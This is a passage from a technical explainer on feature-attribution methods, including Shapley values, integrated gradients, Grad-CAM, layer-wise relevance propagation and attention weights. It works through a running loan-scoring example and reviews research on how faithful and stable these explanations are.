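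Critics of the conditional rule want to add an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature to get 0 if changing it never changes the model's output. In the last row of the table, the credit given to savings violates Dummy but not the null player condition, because knowing about savings changes the average score among matching people. Chen and colleagues show the same effect with data on 25,535 people in a US health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it still received credit under the conditional rule because it is correlated with features that were.

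To support the interventional rule, they trained a model to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then followed each ranking, replacing up to ten features, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. The test favors that rule because it changes a feature without changing anything correlated with it. But revising an application form would change the inputs to a bank's model in the same way, so the interventional ranking is still more useful to an applicant who wants to know what the model reacts to.

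For scientific discovery, however, the conditional rule did better than the interventional rule. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, even if one of those is a true cause. The conditional rule spreads credit across the group, and it recovered more of the 40 genes. The researchers did about as well by applying the interventional rule to a different linear model that itself spreads weight among correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

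The bank example shows what each rule misses. Take the version of the formula with two cancelling terms, +100 for a steady job and −100 for savings. For the successful applicant, the interventional rule gives the job 71.25, low debt 16.25 and savings −50. An auditor would want to know about the penalty on savings, but these values rest partly on combinations of features that the bank has never seen. The conditional rule gives them 10, 17.5 and 10, the same as for the original formula. It would also give these values for a version that uses savings in place of the job, so it can't show which formula the bank is using.

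*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) takes a third position, that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It still recommends interventional values in court and conditional ones in a hospital, and it proposes splitting each conditional value into a direct effect and an effect through other features. For the successful applicant, all 10 points for savings would be indirect, which would at least stop the applicant from concluding that the model had used savings.

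Conditional values are also harder to calculate, just as realistic fill-ins were for SAGE. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as their disadvantage, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two rules as controversial. There is a stronger case for the interventional rule when the decision is about a person and the bank can be held to its formula. Its reliance on unrealistic inputs remains a weakness, and developers can exploit weaknesses in attribution methods to hide what a model relies on.

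Neither rule measures causes in the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts diabetes from a blood reading and from how many carbohydrates the patient has eaten. Eating many carbohydrates gets a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes. The value is negative because a recent meal explains a high reading, which makes diabetes a less likely cause of it. Suggesting a change of diet because of this value would be a mistake.

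### Avoiding the exponential calculation

Each added feature doubles the number of sets, so three features form eight sets and 30 form more than a billion. Each set requires averaging the model's output over many background people. Programs therefore either sample the sets or use the model's structure to reduce the computation.

KernelSHAP samples them. It fits a linear model to inputs with features switched on and off, as LIME does, but it takes the weight of each set T from the Shapley conditions:

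weight of T = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|) ]

C(n, |T|) is the number of sets of size |T|. The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match both exactly. For the successful applicant and the baseline of 40, the constant must be 40 and the two shares must add to 60. That leaves the two cases with one feature on, where the job adds 20 and low debt adds 10. The shares closest to 20 and 10 that add to 60 are 35 and 25, which are the Shapley values.

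KernelSHAP gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full, because they come closest to showing the effect of one feature alone or of removing one from a complete input. With ten features, a set of one gets a weight of 0.1 and a set of five gets about 0.0014. The fit is exact if KernelSHAP covers every set and an estimate if it uses only a sample.

TreeSHAP gives exact values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A tree has only as many possible answers as leaves, and each leaf depends only on the features along its path. Lundberg and colleagues' original algorithm tracks how many sets of features lead to each node without listing the sets. Nadel and Wettenstein use a formula that makes it easy to see why this takes less computation. Suppose the tree reaches a leaf worth w points only when p particular features have the applicant's values and q others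 have the baseline's. That leaf adds w / (p × C(p + q, p)) to the Shapley value of each of the p features and subtracts w / (q × C(p + q, q)) from that of each of the q features.

For the successful applicant and the baseline of 40, a tree that asks about J and then D has four leaves:

| Leaf | Points | J's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job, high debt | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| Job, high debt | 60 | +30 | −30 |
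| No job, low debt | 50 | −25 | +25 |
| Job, low debt | 100 | +50 | +50 |
| Total | | 35 | 25 |

This saves no work with just two features. But a tree with 1,000 leaves needs only 1,000 such steps per comparison, even if the bank records hundreds of features.

Tree methods also have to fill in missing features. Some use one fixed baseline, and others use a background dataset. A third option, path-dependent SHAP, follows both branches at any question about a missing feature and weights each by how many training cases took it. Nadel and Wettenstein consider a background dataset the most accurate option, but it used to be slow because the program compared every applicant with every background case. On data with 3 million rows, 5 million background cases and 127 features, their algorithm took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, while the best earlier method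 needed 44 minutes. No comparable shortcut is known for neural networks in general, so explanations of them usually rely on sampling.

### Different reasons on different runs

Sampling can change the reasons an applicant receives. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. One run of SHAP lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. Another run on the same model and application lists savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

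Hwang and colleagues repeated SHAP five times for each case on four datasets, with 100 background people per run, the number commonly used in the software's tutorials. On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs for one type of neural network. On two smaller datasets, the top feature for the same type of network stayed the same in about 96% of runs. When several features have nearly equal scores, small changes in those scores can reorder them. The scores changed little between runs, so a developer who checked only the scores would have thought the explanations stable. Rankings also varied for confident predictions.

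Replacing the random background with a few typical people found by a clustering program made the runs agree with each other, but on the large credit dataset their top features often differed from those calculated with all the background data. The summary had in effect changed the baseline, and so what the values measured. Using more background people would help, but explaining 9,000 cases once with 100 background people already took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. In Alice's case, the bank would have to admit that it cannot yet name her three main reasons.

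Exact calculation removes this noise, but when features are strongly correlated, retraining the model can still reverse their order of importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### The logical critique

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have argued that SHAP's definition is flawed, so even exact SHAP values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) was an early statement of this view. They use logic to define which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

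*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates this with a model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. For honours students it always predicts 1. For other students it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from a city, 4 if they study arts and come from elsewhere, and 0 if they study any other subject. For an honours student from a city who studies science, being an honours student is the only relevant feature, because it guarantees the prediction of 1.

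The SHAP score for being an honours student is 0. If all combinations of features are equally common, the average prediction is 1.42. It falls to 1 if we first learn that the student is in the honours programme. If we learn this after "city", the prediction falls from 1.67 to 1, but if we learn it after "science", with or without "city", the prediction rises from 0.5 to 1. These changes average to 0 over the six possible orders. The city gets a score of 0.08 and science gets −0.5, although neither could have changed the prediction for this student.

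*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a model for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley score. A milder case occurs in the loan model when the output is the decision (1 for granted, 0 for refused) and the applicant has low debt but no steady job. The missing job guarantees the refusal, so the low debt makes no difference. Yet against the average approval rate of 0.25, the interventional rule gives the job −0.375 and low debt +0.125.

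Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(T) = 1 if the features in T are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature then scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. The honours student's status gets 1 and the other two features get 0. The refused applicant's lack of a job gets 1. The successful applicant's job and low debt get ½ each. These corrected scores show which features secured the outcome, but they no longer divide the points, and they can't show that low debt counted in the refused applicant's favour.

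Sufficiency is easy to check for some models and hard for others. For the hard ones, the group's program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. In the bank's records, nobody without savings ever got a loan, so a check of only those records would find "no savings" sufficient for a refusal too. The corrected score would then give ½ each to the missing job and the missing savings, even though the model doesn't use savings. Like the conditional rule, it would be describing the bank's records instead of its formula.

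Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, although their averages range from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers, with most below 0.5. The two definitions therefore often disagree in practice, but this comparison can't show which serves people better. The researchers go further and call for a reassessment of the most significant findings in the many publications that used SHAP.

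One reply is that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that no useful meaning of importance could assign 0 to a feature that settles the prediction. But *Null importance* (2026) points out that the null player condition guarantees only that a feature which adds nothing gets 0, so a feature that does add something can get 0 too. The honours student's status moves the average up in some orders and down in others, and its score is correctly 0 because these changes cancel out. The definition doesn't support reading that score as "this did not matter", though many users of SHAP probably do read it that way.

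Another objection is that the examples are artificial. Létoffé and colleagues respond with models whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, as they do in much real use, and which still give misleading scores. The problem is therefore not limited to small tables of yes/no features, though constructed examples cannot show how often it affects the models that banks and hospitals use. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from outside the group on explaining the results of database queries, accepts that SHAP fails a natural condition on irrelevant features and suggests other measures derived from Shapley values.

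Molnar offers a more general defence in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, but does not address this critique by name. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, and for an additive model it follows the feature's curve. SHAP therefore gives the expected answer where the right answer is clear, and becomes harder to interpret when features interact. Molnar argues that a few failures don't make a method useless, and reports that different methods usually gave a coherent picture of the same model, while admitting that this evidence is anecdotal. This defence is reasonable for a developer looking for bugs, who can follow up a strange score with further tests. The refused applicant usually gets one explanation and no access to the model, so a method that can credit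 an irrelevant feature needs stronger evidence for that purpose.

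## Attribution from gradients and from attention

LIME and SHAP estimate feature importance by running a model on altered inputs, so a photo with thousands of pixels can take many runs. Someone with access to a neural network's internals can score every pixel at once, because one backward pass through the layers, like those used in training, gives the gradient for every feature.

### From the gradient to integrated gradients

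The successful loan applicant has a steady job (J = 1) and low debt (D = 1), so the gradient is 20 + 30D = 50 for the job and 10 + 30J = 40 for low debt. These add up to 90, as LIME's weights do for a very small neighbourhood, but this applicant scores only 60 points more than one with neither.

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which changes nothing here because both values are 1. For the refused applicant with low debt and no job, the gradient for J is 50, the amount a steady job would add. But gradient times input gives J an attribution of 0, because J is 0, so the method can't attribute a refusal to something the applicant lacks.

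Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of zero, J and D both equal α along the path. The gradient for J is 20 + 30α, which averages 35, and the gradient for D is 10 + 30α, which averages 25. These averages add up to the 60 points to be explained. The attributions add up to the amount to be explained for any baseline, a property called completeness.

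| Method, for the successful applicant | J | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Integrated gradients from J = D = 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients from J = D = ½ | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 |

Other paths would also give complete scores. Changing one feature at a time gives either 20 and 40 or 50 and 10, the two splits that Shapley values average. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with the same role and the same values. Integrated gradients match the Shapley values in this example, but the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and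 colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients also depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur, such as half a job. If the last term of the loan formula were 30J²D instead of 30JD, every real applicant would get the same score, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. But integrated gradients would give the job 40 and low debt 20. Shapley values with the same baseline would stay at 35 and 25, because they use only 0 and 1 for J and D.

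In practice, a program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. With ten points, the loan applicant's attributions are 36.5 and 26.5, which total 63 instead of 60. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and recommend checking it.

### When the gradient is almost zero

Averaging gradients along a path also fixes a more serious problem with plain gradients, called saturation. Suppose the bank converts the score into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = (score − 70)/5. The successful applicant's probability is 99.8%, but it would be 1.8% without the job. Yet the gradient for the job is only about 0.025, because the curve is almost flat near 100%. The path from zero crosses the steep part of the curve, so integrated gradients give the job about 0.57 and low debt about 0.42.

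The result still depends on the baseline. Image researchers often use a black one, so black pixels in the input get a score of 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0. A network could identify a crow by its black feathers, and the explanation would not show them. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline that represents each word as a list of zeros, a list that doesn't correspond to any real word.

The method showed that a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed was using the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

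*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared methods on three artificial tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six mattered. The average rank correlation with the correct scores was 0.40 to 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.47 to 0.64 for SHAP. Integrated gradients took about two seconds per task, compared with 33 for SHAP, but put 25% to 53% of the credit on irrelevant features. Katakam's new method had the highest correlation on every task. However, the correct scores came from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained networks. A network that has memorised noise in its training data may use features that are irrelevant to that rule, and a faithful method should then give them credit.

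### Grad-CAM: a coarse map of an image

Scores for single pixels often look like speckle. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, scores larger regions instead. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and in the last such layer the patterns may be parts of objects. Grad-CAM takes three steps:

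1. Find the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to every cell of every map in that layer.
2. Average the gradients over each map k to get one weight for it, αₖ.
3. Multiply each map Aₖ by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with 0.

The last operation is called ReLU, so the formula is

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose two maps have two cells each. The first map has the values 3 and 0 and a weight of 2, and the second has the values 1 and 2 and a weight of −1. The heatmap's left cell is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Its right cell is 2 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, which becomes 0. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heatmap had 14 × 14 cells, which they stretched over the photo.

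Researchers trained one network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of an image would support a class, even one the network has rejected. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photo of a dog and a cat so that the network was more than 99.99% sure it showed an airliner. The heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, but a user who saw only that heatmap could not tell that the network had failed to recognise the dog.

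### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. For an ordinary layer, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j. R is relevance, the share of the output assigned to a unit, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

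For example, if a unit receives the values 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −2, the inputs contribute 6 and −2, for a total of 4. If the unit has a relevance of 8, the first input gets 8 × 6/4 = 12 and the second gets 8 × (−2)/4 = −4. These add up to 8, so relevance is conserved, apart from any share that goes to constant terms in the network.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input in networks that use only ReLU and have no constant terms. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on the layers in between, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients always give the same scores for two such networks.

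Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need extra rules. An attention layer computes a raw score for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products. According to *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), gradients are unreliable in transformers mainly because of attention and the layers that rescale values.

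Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and we can set its relevance to 6. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so the values receive relevance of 4 and 2. This attribution doesn't explain why the network attended to the first token so much more.

AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The values get 2 and 1, and so do the attention weights. It then uses gradient times input to pass the weights' 3 points back through softmax. If the raw scores were 1.39 and 0, the first score would get −0.55 and the second would get 0. The negative sign makes sense, because attending more to the token worth 5 means attending less to the one worth 10.

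This step does not conserve relevance, since 3 points go in and −0.55 comes out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) justifies it by noting that softmax gives positive weights even when every raw score is 0, so part of its output behaves like a constant term. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) finds that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also break conservation because they assign no relevance to each token's position in the text.

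Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on two language models and an image transformer, and that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It also scores units inside the network, which they used to find a unit linked to the output "Arctic". Switching that unit off and others on changed the output to "Desert" or "Candy Store", which is direct evidence that these units affect what the model writes.

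### Heatmaps that ignore the network

A heatmap that outlines the bird in a photo may not explain the network's output, because an ordinary edge detector would outline the bird too, without using the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The new network can only guess on new images, so a method that explains what a network has learned should give different heatmaps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

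Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first test because their heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation image by a Grad-CAM heatmap.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird remained visible after several groups of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the picture's structure appears in the heatmap whatever the gradients are. Someone who looked only at the heatmap's brightness could mistake that structure for an explanation.

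These results cast doubt on earlier evidence from a user study. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers Guided Grad-CAM images from two networks that made the same correct predictions, and on average the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable. But the networks had different architectures, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that a heatmap can reflect a network's architecture even if it doesn't depend on the trained weights. The workers may have been responding partly to the difference in architecture.

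*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the first test depends on the images. If a photo contains one obvious object, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. On this evidence, failing the original test does not prove that a method always ignores the weights. Passing it also proves little, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

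### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights seem to explain a network's prediction. The network already computes them and uses them to reach its answer, and they add up to 1, so they look like shares of importance. Many researchers have published texts with the words that have the highest weights highlighted as the reasons for a prediction.

An attention weight measures how much of a token's internal representation the layer passes on, not how much the word itself mattered. That representation may already contain information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on "was" could pass on information about "waste" from earlier in the sentence.

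Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, followed by one attention layer. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted each word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement for film reviews was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention layer, agreement with gradients was about 0.65 on both tasks, which suggests that this mixing causes much of the disagreement.

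They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 either way. There were exceptions, such as medical records in which a few words clearly indicated diabetes. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

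Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to highlight the attended words as the ones responsible for a prediction. They acknowledged that gradients and deletion are not ground truth either, and that the network might never produce the attention weights they had found.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on that last point. The network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so a fair alternative set of weights has to come from a network that produces them for every text. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention, either. Giving every word the same weight lowered the score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so unsurprisingly other weights worked there too.

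They then trained a rival network to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from that model's. On film reviews, the rival matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights carried real information by giving them to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

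| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the rival's weights were much worse. So the original weights were not arbitrary. They identified words that are useful for the task, but a useful word is not necessarily the reason for a particular prediction.

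The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a network can often reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, so the weights alone do not establish why it made that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this for some classification tasks and advised against treating attention as the only faithful explanation, but they also showed that trained attention weights contain meaningful information. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train alternative models with different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

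Both papers studied networks with a single attention layer. A transformer has many, each with several attention mechanisms called heads, and between them are other layers that also store knowledge. Attention weights are also the same for every possible output, so they can't separate the reasons the model favoured one word from the reasons it rejected another.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined attention in a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. It looked at cases where the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, and compared those where the model avoided it with those where the model used it. The forbidden word in the instruction received a 0.012 share of attention when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it, while "Do not" received 0.006 both times. Attention at that step therefore did not reveal why the model followed the instruction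 in only some cases. However, these figures are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads. This is one reason to learn from data how much each head should count.

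## How to test whether an explanation is true, and what the tests show

An explanation can pass the randomisation checks and still be unfaithful, so researchers also need something to compare it with. They may delete features, retrain the model, set up a test where the right answer is known in advance, or ask people to use the explanation. Each of these approaches can give misleading results.

### Four tests and their flaws

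A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. For the successful loan applicant, removing the steady job lowers the score from 100 to 50, and removing low debt lowers it to 60. The test therefore favours interventional Shapley values, which rank the job first, over conditional ones, which rank low debt first. But like shuffling, the test relies on inputs that were absent from the model's training data, such as an applicant with savings and no steady job.

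Deletion tests also favour methods based on deletion. If a method scores each feature by how much the output falls without it, its top feature is the one whose removal causes the largest fall, so no other method can beat it at the first step. The choice of replacement values can also favour a method. For example, a test that blacks out pixels favours integrated gradients with a black baseline, because that method measures changes from black.

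Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test from 2019, avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model after each removal. Katakam used it to compare five attribution methods on census records and credit card records. For each method, Katakam averaged the scores over the training data to get one ranking, replaced the top 5% to 50% of features with their average values, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. On the census data, average accuracy was between 78.8% and 80.1% for every method, compared with 81.5% with all features. Integrated gradients ranked first on the census data but fourth on the credit card data. Removing features reduced accuracy so little that the test could barely distinguish the methods.

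Overlapping features may explain this, and they are a serious problem for ROAR. Like drop-and-refit importance, ROAR gives a steady job no credit in the loan data, because a retrained model can use savings instead. It would therefore give a better score to a ranking that puts low debt first, even though the bank's formula relies more on the job. ROAR also tests a single ranking for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation for a particular applicant was right. People who use explanations often have no access to the underlying model, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, so they can't retrain it.

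Artificial tasks avoid these problems because the correct scores are known in advance. In Katakam's tasks, LIME's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the correct ones when the rule was linear, which suits LIME's linear fit, but 0.23 when features interacted.

It is hard to decide which scores are correct. In the loan model, a steady job could reasonably get 20, 35 or 50 points, and any choice favours methods that split the bonus the same way. For two of the three tasks, Katakam calculated the correct scores by multiplying each input by the gradient of the true rule, and the new method that came first is a filtered form of gradient times input. This similarity can't fully explain the new method's success, since ordinary gradient times input did worse than SHAP on both tasks. Planted answers are most reliable for features that should score zero, like savings in the loan model.

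Researchers can also test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the model will do in a new case. This is closer to how people use explanations, but people might predict correctly from common sense, so the test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. Being able to predict a model also doesn't mean people can use it well. In the apartment experiments, seeing the small model's weights helped people predict its prices but didn't help them correct its mistakes.

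Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness, so a method can pass some tests and fail others.

### Opposite models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at some of the tasks people use them for. These include deciding whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

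The proof covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the feature scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output minus its average over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate effects, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get in a model that contained only its own effect.

Suppose a bank scores applicants only on how many years they have lived at their current address. Half of the people in the baseline have just moved, and the other half moved ten years ago. The table gives two invented models' outputs, which follow straight lines between these points.

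| Years at address | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Models A and B both give a score of 50 to an applicant who has lived at the same address for five years. The average over the baseline is 30 for both models, so any complete method must attribute 20 points to the feature. But one more year at that address would add 10 points under model A and subtract 10 under model B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether another year would raise or lower the applicant's score.

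The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Choose two behaviours to tell apart within a small range around the input, such as rising and falling.
2. For each behaviour, take a model that behaves this way within the range and ignores all other features. By linearity, the feature's score is the one it would get on its own, and by completeness that is f(x) minus the baseline average.
3. Outside the range, tilt each model up or down until its baseline average gives the score we want. This does not affect its behaviour near the input.
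4. Give both models the same score. Any rule that uses only the scores must then treat the two models alike.

Now suppose such a rule answers "rising" with probability p when it sees this score. It is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models of the first kind, and sensitivity as its lowest chance across all models of the second kind. Their theorem is

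specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin already reaches 1.

The third step requires some baseline cases to lie outside the range around the input. It also requires the set of possible models to include lines that bend, which ReLU neural networks can produce but linear models can't.

The same trick can produce different scores for models that behave identically near the input. If model A gave 20 instead of 0 to people who had just moved, the applicant's score would fall from 20 to 10, even though the model's outputs near five years would be the same.

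### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that training on real data produces pairs like A and B. The scores are still correct, since both models place the applicant 20 points above the baseline average, but it is a mistake to read that number as a prediction of what another year would do. The proof covers the interventional form of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional form but leave it to later work.

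They also proved a result for randomly chosen functions, not just the worst case. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline.

Researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 cases per network. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature-importance scores predicted the result. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. All of the methods were close to guessing on images, but the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, so this result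 may not apply to larger patches.

Plain gradients can distinguish models A and B because the slope at five years is 10 in one and −10 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, but the slope at one point may not indicate how the model responds to a larger change.

Researchers draw conclusions that the theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers inferred that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results.

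Their remedy is to state the task precisely and then query the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere within a range δ of a feature, and knows that the output can't change more than L times as fast as the feature. A bump of height ε within the range must then be at least 2ε/L wide at its base, or it would be too steep. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries find such a response with probability

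1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features they estimate that a success rate above 90% takes about 20,000. A bank or an auditor could run that many, but a refused applicant usually can't run any.

### When an explanation reveals anything new

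*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation of one case reveals anything about the model's predictions for other cases. It starts with all the models that a user considers possible. The prediction narrows this set, and the explanation may narrow it further. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some combination of predictions on other cases that was still possible after the user saw the prediction. Formally, this must happen with a probability above zero when those cases are a large enough random sample.

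| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
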